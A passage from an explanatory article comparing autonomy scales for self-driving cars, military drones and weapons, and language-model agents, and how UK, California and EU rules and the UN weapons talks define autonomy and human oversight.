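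Even the operational design domain may not have changed. SAE International defines it by the conditions for which a feature was designed, whereas the DMV changed what Waymo was allowed to do. Similarly, SAE International says a car that can drive on every US road can still be Level 5 if the law stops it from crossing into Canada. The DMV's order clearly reduced the cars' permitted autonomy, but by itself it did not change their autonomous capability or their weakness around construction zones.

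### The standard's defence and its critics

The main defence of the levels is that SAE International wrote them to assign roles, and they do this clearly. For example, a driver must watch the road at Level 2 but may stop doing so at Level 3 while the system is engaged. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) traces how the standard began as a shared vocabulary for engineers and later gave more attention to human roles. The 2026 edition states that it is not a safety standard. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, describes J3016 as an engineering standard that isn't really aimed at the public.

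This is a good answer to the complaint that the levels don't measure safety. It is less convincing for complaints about how people use the levels, because the 2021 edition names law, media and public discourse among the fields in which the standard should be useful, so the scale will reach many people who never read its definitions.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman (2026), an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to how the industry describes its remote staff. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Under SAE International's definitions, most of these people are assistants, not drivers, because they don't steer or brake. But the Austin incident supports his second point, since the car went past the bus only because it was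 uncertain and its assistant gave it a wrong answer. An evaluator who tested the car with an assistant who was always right would have missed the problem.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Such help wouldn't change the cars' level, but SAE International's vocabulary gives the argument some support. The 2021 edition avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outsiders for important functions. Under that edition, systems that depend on outsiders in this way should be considered "cooperative rather than autonomous". A Level 4 robotaxi that needs advice to get round a construction site may therefore not be autonomous.

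## Autonomy scales for drones and weapons

SAE International's levels count how many of a driver's tasks the car has taken over. A drone has no driver on board, and one person may be in charge of several drones, so military engineers needed a different basis for their scales. They tried more than one kind of scale before a panel of Pentagon advisers recommended abandoning levels.

### Clough's levels

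In 2002 Bruce Clough, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published a scale of "autonomous control levels" for unmanned aircraft:

- At level 0, a person flies the aircraft remotely.
- At levels 1 and 2, the aircraft carries out a mission planned in advance, which can change during the flight at level 2.
- At levels 3 and 4, it copes with faults and unexpected events, and then adapts to them.
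- At levels 5 and 6, several aircraft coordinate with each other, and then cooperate as a group.
- At levels 7 to 9, they understand more and more of the battlefield around them.
- At level 10, they are fully autonomous.

An evaluator separately assesses how the aircraft observes its surroundings, interprets them, decides and acts. Clough also distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones. An ordinary autopilot is automatic because it carries out its plan exactly as programmed, whereas an autonomous system can select its own actions.

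The scale mostly measures capability, so a group of drones that can cooperate is at level 6 even if a person has to approve every move. A drone that flies a fixed route with its radio off is at level 1, although nobody can stop it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale for undersea vehicles would rank the fixed-route drone above the group.

Clough's scale also combines independence with teamwork. A single drone has no obvious way past level 4, however well it works alone, because the next levels require other aircraft.

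### Three scores instead of one

Other parts of the US government had their own autonomy levels, so the standards agency NIST set up a working group to agree on a common approach. NIST lists participants from the armed services, the energy and transport departments and industry. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) details the group's framework, which scores a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people.

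Suppose one drone does two jobs. On Monday it photographs a pipeline in open desert, and nobody contacts it for six hours. On Tuesday it searches a forest for a missing hiker in bad weather, while an operator confirms each turn and each possible sighting. With illustrative scores out of 10, the results might be:

| Axis | Pipeline | Missing hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental difficulty | 2 | 6 |
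| Independence from people | 9 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4.3** | **4.3** |

Averaging the axes gives both jobs the same score, although the drone does almost all of Monday's job alone and almost none of Tuesday's. Different weights would separate the two jobs, but the ranking would then depend on the weights. No set of weights would suit both an engineer who wants to know whether the drone can handle a forest and an auditor who wants to know who controls it, because they need different axes.

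Only the third axis is directly about who decides, and it overlaps with the others. NIST's background slides list independence from the operator's communication link under environmental difficulty, which makes sense in engineering terms because hills and jamming are features of the environment. But losing the link also stops the operator from intervening, so an evaluator who recorded it only as environmental difficulty would miss a change in who controls the drone.

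### Functions instead of levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense (DoD), published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012. In briefing slides on the report, the board told the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It instead recommended working out which mental tasks to delegate to a person and which to a computer.

One reason was that levels focus attention on the computer, when a mission's result depends on how the computer and its operators work together. Another was that one machine can be at several levels at once, as Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages also imply. The drone looking for the hiker, for example, may hold its altitude without help, suggest where to search next and leave the decision to send rescuers entirely to people.

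The Board also thought that arguments over definitions had wasted time and money and might be adding to fears of uncontrolled machines. FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) explains that by "autonomy" the Board meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, not computers taking uncontrolled action. The Board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, so its criticism of levels was not an argument for caution.

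Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their article on the myths of autonomous systems in response to this report, and they also rejected autonomy levels as a scientific basis for planning. The Board's slides add that as individual parts of a system become more autonomous, the critical problems shift to coordination between people and machines at different ranks. For instance, if a drone replans its own route, the pilot may have less to do and the officer who keeps aircraft apart may have more.

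When a drone's autonomy is described by a list of functions, nobody can compare two drones at a glance or write "level 4" into a contract. Rules for weapons avoid part of this problem because they focus on one function, selecting and engaging targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common labels for weapons describe how much control a person has over that function. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for human input before it continues. With a person on the loop, it continues by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. The first corresponds to an approval gate and the second to a power to interrupt.

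War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* treats this relationship as one of three independent dimensions of autonomy, alongside the machine's complexity and the type of decision it automates. A smoke alarm and a landmine, for example, are both simple devices that work with people out of the loop, but they differ in the type of decision they automate, because the landmine's can kill someone.

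"On the loop" is the least reliable of these labels. A commentary from eVTOL News distinguishes supervision, which requires the ability and willingness to intervene, from observation. Suppose a defensive weapon fires two seconds after it detects a threat, and its operator needs four seconds to understand the screen and press a button. She would be labeled "on the loop", but she couldn't stop the first shot. An evaluator would have to time both the weapon and the operator to check the label.

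### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) considers it inadequate and finds that it does not radically change the original policy.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, determine when to fire, and guide itself to the target.

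The directive therefore classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by whether a person can still stop the attack. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous even if its operator could call off every shot, while a "fire and forget" missile that nobody can call back can count as semi-autonomous. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive sets no fixed minimum for that judgment.

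A new version may follow, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS wants the definitions to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would help where one program picks targets from images and a different machine attacks them, because each could look harmless under a definition that covers only single weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for smaller changes, since people routinely confuse the existing categories.

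### A drone that loses its radio link

In Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals, manufacturers have fitted some attack drones with software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. Suppose a commander sends a pilot to search an area. The pilot flies a drone there, sees an armoured vehicle and marks it as the target. The link fails a few seconds before impact, and the drone guides itself the rest of the way.

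The commander chooses the area and the pilot chooses the vehicle while the link is working. Once the link fails, neither can change anything. If the crew then climbs out to surrender, the pilot may not see it, and she couldn't stop the attack if she did. She is in the loop when she chooses the target but not when the drone strikes, so a single label for the whole attack would leave out one of these facts.

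The pilot chose the vehicle, but the drone can still affect what happens. It may lose track of the vehicle, confuse it with another one nearby, or break off the attack if its designers gave it a rule for doing so. No constraint layer stands between its processing and the effect in those last seconds, so if the software followed a different vehicle, the drone would hit that one instead. Its retained autonomy over the last stretch is nearly complete, although its permitted autonomy covers only the vehicle the pilot marked.

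The classification depends on what the pilot had done before the link failed and on what the drone does next:

| Before the link failed | What the drone does next | Who selected the target | Type under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot marked one vehicle | Continues towards it | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot marked a group of three vehicles | Hits one of the three | The pilot chose the group; the drone chose the vehicle | Semi-autonomous |
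| The pilot marked nothing | Abandons the attack | Nobody | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot marked nothing | Attacks any vehicle that fits a stored description | The drone, within limits that somebody set in advance | Autonomous |

The original 2012 directive explicitly required designers to ensure that, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

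*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack that belongs in the last row. About two years earlier, ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that, once the drones are launched at a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead". People chose the place and the time, so they were pivotal too. But nobody had selected the individuals who died, while the pilot in the example had looked at one particular vehicle.

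### The UN talks and the human role

As of March 2026, international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A group of government experts had been working on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in during those tasks.

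A system has to do all three things in that list to qualify. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports concern that restoring "identify" to the draft would narrow the definition. A government might argue, for example, that a person who describes the target in advance has already identified it. The draft therefore adds that a system can still qualify if a human operator sets the target's parameters.

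Before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said he read the definition as depending on what a system "is capable of", not what it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have picked, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category still falls under the definition. The three marked vehicles in the table seem to be a group that the attackers picked.

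The chair's reading and the US directive could classify the same drone differently. Suppose a drone's software could search for targets alone, but its makers intend it to attack only what a pilot has marked. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, which classifies by intent, but the UN definition may cover it because of its capability. A capability test is harder to evade by declaring a harmless purpose, but it could cover many weapons whose users always select the target themselves. It also leaves open whether a software lock removes a capability or only forbids its use.

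For the human role, the December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It avoids the more demanding-sounding term "meaningful human control". The UNODA (2026) page for the talks lists an event in September on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The draft phrase doesn't state how much control is enough, but the measures under it are more specific:

- People responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out autonomously.
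- The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself.

An inspector could check several of these limits. A weapon that may search one square kilometre for ten minutes and attack once has far fewer options than one that may roam a region all day, even if people are out of the loop in both cases.

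States disagreed about how much the wording requires. Turkey's delegate said the wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on the human role and to either adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but called for it to also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying only civilians again before the strike. A tank remains a military object however long the weapon takes to reach it, so a decision made in advance is less likely to be out of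 date.

The experts adopted their report by consensus, but only after concessions. The chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

The treaty's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) likewise describes a failure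 to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. Because the process runs by consensus, any state can veto a stricter definition of the human role.

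## Autonomy levels for language-model agents

Rules for autonomous weapons can focus on a single function, but a single language-model agent may edit code, send emails and buy software. Anyone who rates its autonomy must therefore first decide what to assess. Some researchers rate what the user does, while others rate what the agent does, what its code allows or what its owner permits. Most of their scales have five or six levels, but the same level number can describe very different arrangements on different scales.

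### The user's role

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role in the work. They illustrate the levels with an imagined agent whose model and tools stay fixed. At every level, the user makes the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Managing the plan, and invoking or approving each action |
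| L2 | Collaborator | They divide up a shared plan | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback, not just approval |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Approving actions, and setting when the agent must ask |
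| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

Only the design changes from row to row, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. One product can have controls from several levels, so a rater has to decide which control counts. For example, a developer can usually edit her coding agent's files herself, as at L2, even if the agent contacts her only for approval, as at L4.

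Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would give the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It would run its own private tests and issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

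Other developers could read the certificate before connecting the agent to their own. A team of only L1 agents would be useless because they would all wait for instructions. A team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

The proposed test is an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark, *T*, and runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no user. An agent that reaches *T* is at L5. Otherwise, a standby user, either a person or another AI, gives approvals and refusals, as at L4. If the agent still falls short, the user becomes more involved with each round until it passes. The least involvement the agent needed to pass determines its level.

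This procedure makes the rating depend on capability again. Suppose the designers of two agents chose identical controls, but one agent has a stronger model and passes alone, while the other passes only with a user's expert advice. The test would put the first at L5 and the second at L3. The rating also depends on the pass mark, *T*. An agent that scores 70 per cent alone and 90 per cent with approvals is at L5 if *T* is 60 per cent and at L4 if *T* is 80 per cent.

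### The agent's role and its tasks

Morris and colleagues' 2023 scale rates the AI's role instead of the user's. Lassiter and Bent summarise its five levels, from 1 to 5, as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. The terms the two scales share are easy to confuse. At Morris and colleagues' level 2, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person invokes it, whereas at Feng and colleagues' L3, the user is the consultant and the AI leads. Morris and colleagues also expected autonomy to rise as capabilities progressed, but a developer using Feng and colleagues' levels can keep a very capable agent at L1.

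*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels of driving automation to AI agents. The scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge) dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. At A.3, it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for "critical determinations". The wording combines skill with supervision, so a rater may not know how to rate an agent that could make the critical decisions well but has to ask the principal.

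Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy separately from autonomy, on a scale from E.0 to E.5 that combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is. They place both AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at autonomy level A.3. AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy because it can affect only a simulated board, while Claude gets E.3 because it can operate a computer. A Waymo car gets A.4 and E.4. They suggest that empowerment, scaled from 0 to 1, could measure an agent's control within an environment, but this scaling requires a maximum, which is hard to define for an agent on the open web.

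Lassiter and Bent's compendium classifies Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as centred on the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues' on the AI's role, and Feng and colleagues' on the user's role. It also gives Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as an example of an evaluation that relies on capability benchmarks, which is only partly right because no benchmark score shows whether a principal keeps oversight. The compendium groups an OECD scale with Feng and colleagues' as user-centred. The OECD scale distinguishes systems that only recommend, those that act if a person approves, those that act unless a person stops them, and those that act entirely alone. These descriptions fit single actions better than whole agents, so one agent can be at several OECD levels at once.

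Equivalent levels can have different numbers on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used agents, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' L2. The scales' top levels also differ. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts browser agents at L4 to L5. These can both be right because an agent can do a narrow job without its user and still be unable to do most things alone.

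Two other scales use different criteria. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes levels that rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's six-level scale, on which an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in that study sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they rate only L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. A reader could easily mistake this low rating for a sign of close supervision.

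### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score agents' autonomy without running them in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They read each agent's orchestration code, the software that passes information between a language model, its tools and its users. They then score the agent on five attributes, two about its impact and three about oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
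|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | The internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on turns | No limit |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
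| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents. Many of the attributes correspond to a setting that an inspector can search for, such as "human_input_mode", which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight scored "higher" for actions, seven for environment, seven for human in the loop and none for observability. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode them to run code outside the protective container.

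Code inspection requires few resources and can't cause an accident, and it could cover thousands of open-source projects. However, a setting can give a false impression of oversight. Even in "always" mode, an agent may continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent consulted a person, but the sub-agents that carried out the work did not. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions require approval, which the setting alone doesn't show.

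### Separate levels for capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, give each system two levels.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns results when called | People do the task and call the agent for parts of it |
| 2 | Helps people decide | The agent advises, and people act |
| 3 | Completes tasks that people define | The agent acts under supervision |
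| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | The agent pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation | The agent acts alone within policies set in advance |

Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits the permission it can have. A C3 system, for example, can have at most A3 permission. If the risk is unacceptable, they then lower the permission level until it is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

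Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to a deployed system that maintains data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, a coordinating agent passes the work to specialised sub-agents. One locates the gaps, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and another starts a job to fill the gaps. Each sub-agent is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates them. The company runs it at A3, so a person approves consequential actions. An uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data or waste a lot of computing power. The company would not need to reassess the system's capability to run it at A2, where it would only recommend repairs.

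A second system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 unstructured reports to review each year. It is at C3, but ExxonMobil only lets it advise (A2), because engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed underground.

A3 is the weak point because it covers three different safeguards: an action needs approval, people can reverse it, or people can limit the damage. An agent that has to wait for approval can therefore be at the same level as one that acts first and is corrected later.

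### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose a coding agent edits and tests files freely but must ask before it deploys. Its user approves every request without opening it.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird et al., 2026) adapts another scale from earlier work on automation to study how much autonomy 448 Microsoft developers would accept. The scale separates who decides from who acts. At L3, nothing the AI produces counts until the developer approves it. At L4, the AI acts on its own decision unless the developer vetoes it.

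| Scale | Rating | Fact behind the rating | Evidence a rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | The agent contacts the user only for approval | The product's controls, or an assisted evaluation |
| Morris and colleagues | 2 or 4 | It starts only when a person invokes it (2), but then leads the work (4) | How the person and the AI divide the work |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It does most tasks alone but needs input on a critical one | What it can do alone, and when the principal steps in |
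| OECD | Two levels | It deploys only if a person approves; it edits unless a person stops it | The rule for each action |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | L3 for deploying, L4 for editing | The user must sign off on deployments but not on edits | The rule for each action |
| Mirsky | L2 or L3 | Asking because a rule requires it doesn't show that the agent knows its limits | Tests on tasks beyond its competence |
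| Cihon and colleagues | Higher for actions, middle for human in the loop; the rest depend on its settings | It runs code, and it consults the user about some steps | The orchestration code |
| Zheng and colleagues | C4 and A3 | It can finish the whole job, but it has to wait before deploying | A capability assessment and a risk review |

The agent would probably rank high on the scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, since the model chooses most of the steps and the user contributes little. A rater would need the code and a record of what the user supplied.

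The approval gate causes most of the disagreement. It lowers the agent's permission level without affecting its capability level, and it gives the agent more than one rating on scales that treat each action separately. The gate is the defining feature of L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but is irrelevant on Mirsky's.

The column of deciding facts omits the user's habit of approving everything. If she started reading every request and refusing the bad ones, the agent would lose much of its retained autonomy over deployment, but all these ratings could stay the same. If the company instead removed the gate, the agent's permission would rise from A3 to A4 and its OECD level for deployment would also rise, even though the same code would go live because she was already approving everything.

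Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions about L4, and they point out that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to make money may be about as risky as an L5 agent that makes money alone. However, their assisted evaluation wouldn't reveal a user's habit of approving everything, because that standby user would still count as an approver and the agent would still be rated L4.

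### Agreement between raters

Two people could assign the coding agent different autonomy levels even when using the same scale, as the row for Morris and colleagues shows. Few studies have measured how often this happens.

Cihon and colleagues' three raters had an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human in the loop. It was lowest, at 0.30, for actions, the attribute that most directly concerns the agent's power. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

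In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two of the authors separately rated how much people delegated to AI in 20 work sessions, using a five-level scale. They chose the same level in half of the sessions and never differed by more than one level. Rating observed behaviour could detect a user who approves everything without reading it, but one level is a large error on a five-level scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, one level can separate a user who approves consequential actions from one who can only watch.

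In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), experts rated work tasks, rather than agents, by how much human involvement each would need. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ratings may depend more on the evidence raters see than on who the raters are. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate the engineering maturity of 30 agents, which is a different property from autonomy. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. An autonomy rating based on a product's documentation might similarly change once the rater sees the code or a week of logs.

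The AI Agent Index applies Feng and colleagues' levels to real products, but it bases its ratings on public information, not experiments. Its annotators found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 entries. This is weak evidence of agreement on autonomy levels, because a second annotator reviewed existing entries and most entries concerned other topics. Zheng and colleagues leave the consistency of their ratings to future work.

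### When another agent is the supervisor

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI, so an agent whose approvals come from another agent that requested the work is at L4, just as it would be with a human approver. If a certificate gave only the level, a buyer could not tell from it whether any person was involved.

Their definition works less well for a separate AI reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier didn't request the work, so it doesn't count as the user. Transferring approvals from the developer to the classifier therefore moves the agent towards L5, even though the classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did in Anthropic's August test.

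Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count control by another AI system as external control, so a strict AI supervisor could keep an agent's level low. The OECD scale is based on human involvement alone, so an agent that only another AI can stop is at the top. Cihon and colleagues would also give that agent the highest score for human in the loop, although their assessment of orchestration might include a reviewing agent.

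*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng and colleagues' levels with twelve risk scores to sort agents into low, medium and high risk. A group of agents gets the highest tier of any member, and an agent that supervises others scores at least medium for its control over them. Adding an AI supervisor to a low-risk agent therefore raises the pair to medium risk, even if the supervisor only blocks mistakes. This is prudent, since a faulty supervisor can spread its errors to every agent it controls, but it means a company can't lower its risk rating by adding an effective supervisor.

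## How laws and company policies use autonomy ratings

Autonomy certificates for AI agents are still only a proposal, but some laws and company policies already set rules based on how autonomous a system is. A system's autonomy can determine whether a person in the driver's seat has committed a crime, or how heavily a developer must guard a model. These rules use "autonomy" in different senses, so the same system can count as autonomous under one rule and not under another.

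### The UK test: is anyone watching?

Section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The law firm Slaughter and May concludes in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* that "hands off, eyes on" driver assistance should fail this test, however well the car steers. This puts the dividing line between SAE Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, and Level 3, where the driver may stop watching it.

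The person monitoring the car can be somewhere else. If a company had staff watching each car by camera, ready to brake, its cars would probably not be travelling autonomously. Remote assistants who only respond to occasional requests from a car probably wouldn't count as monitoring it, because they don't control its motion or watch it continuously.

Read literally, the definition also covers a Level 2 car whose driver is watching a film. That driver gets none of the legal benefits, because they apply only to vehicles that the government has authorised. The government can authorise a vehicle only if its manufacturer designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Act ties this assessment to particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in city centres. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds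 that the government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Once an authorised feature is driving, the person in a position to take control becomes the "user-in-charge". Under section 47, she commits no offence for the way the car drives, with some exceptions. For example, she isn't guilty if the car runs a red light, although she would be in a Level 2 car. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that these provisions were not yet in force a year after the Act became law. The government has been aiming to bring them into force in the second half of 2027.

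The monitoring condition comes close to measuring retained autonomy, because someone who is watching and ready to brake can often change what happens. But the condition depends on why the person is watching, not on whether they could react in time, so a car whose monitor was too slow to intervene would still not count as travelling autonomously.

### California's permits and the maker's choice of level

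California's vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person's active physical control or monitoring. The state's DMV applies this definition to SAE Levels 3 to 5. A company needs one permit to test such a car with a safety driver, another to test it without one, and a third to deploy it for public use. For driverless testing, the company must certify that the car is at Level 4 or 5. Level 2 driver-assistance features don't need any of these permits.

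Uber challenged this boundary in December 2016, when it began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous because an engineer sat behind the wheel and had to monitor them. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its cars to Arizona but obtained a California permit a few months later.

Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, later released under California's public-records law, it classified its automated city-driving feature as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it constantly. It expected the final version to stay at Level 2. The DMV accepted this, so Tesla did not need an autonomous-vehicle permit for the customers trying the feature and did not have to report their disengagements. In January 2022, after videos of dangerous use appeared,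 the DMV told Tesla it was reconsidering.

If Tesla had intended the same software to drive unsupervised, the feature would have been at Level 3 or higher and the permit rules would have applied. A road test could not have determined the level, because an SAE level depends on the role the designers intend for the driver. The lower level limited Tesla's duties and left the customer responsible for the driving. The UK system gives makers the opposite incentive, because a maker that wants to offer its customers protection from prosecution has to seek authorisation and accept the duties that come with it.

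### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act doesn't contain a scale for these levels. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* explains that the definition excludes systems requiring full manual control, while those with some independence from human intervention meet its autonomy requirement.

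The guidelines set a very low threshold for independence. A system meets it if it generates the output itself, even if people supply its inputs by hand. A chatbot that only responds to typed questions therefore qualifies, as does an agent that runs all week. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* calls the definition opaque and argues that the guidelines make it even less clear.

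Whether an AI system is subject to strict duties under the EU AI Act depends mostly on its use. Screening job applicants or assessing credit, for example, can make it "high-risk". But Article 6(3) exempts some systems in these areas if they pose no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This condition is closer to retained autonomy than anything in the Act's definition of an AI system. A program that only sorts applications into folders may be exempt, while one whose ranking determines whom a recruiter interviews probably isn't.

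The provider makes and documents this assessment itself, so here too the maker's own classification can determine which duties apply. A provider whose system ranks job applicants might argue that the ranking is only advice because a recruiter makes every decision. If the recruiter always interviews the top five, the ranking influences the outcome, but the provider may never see how she uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

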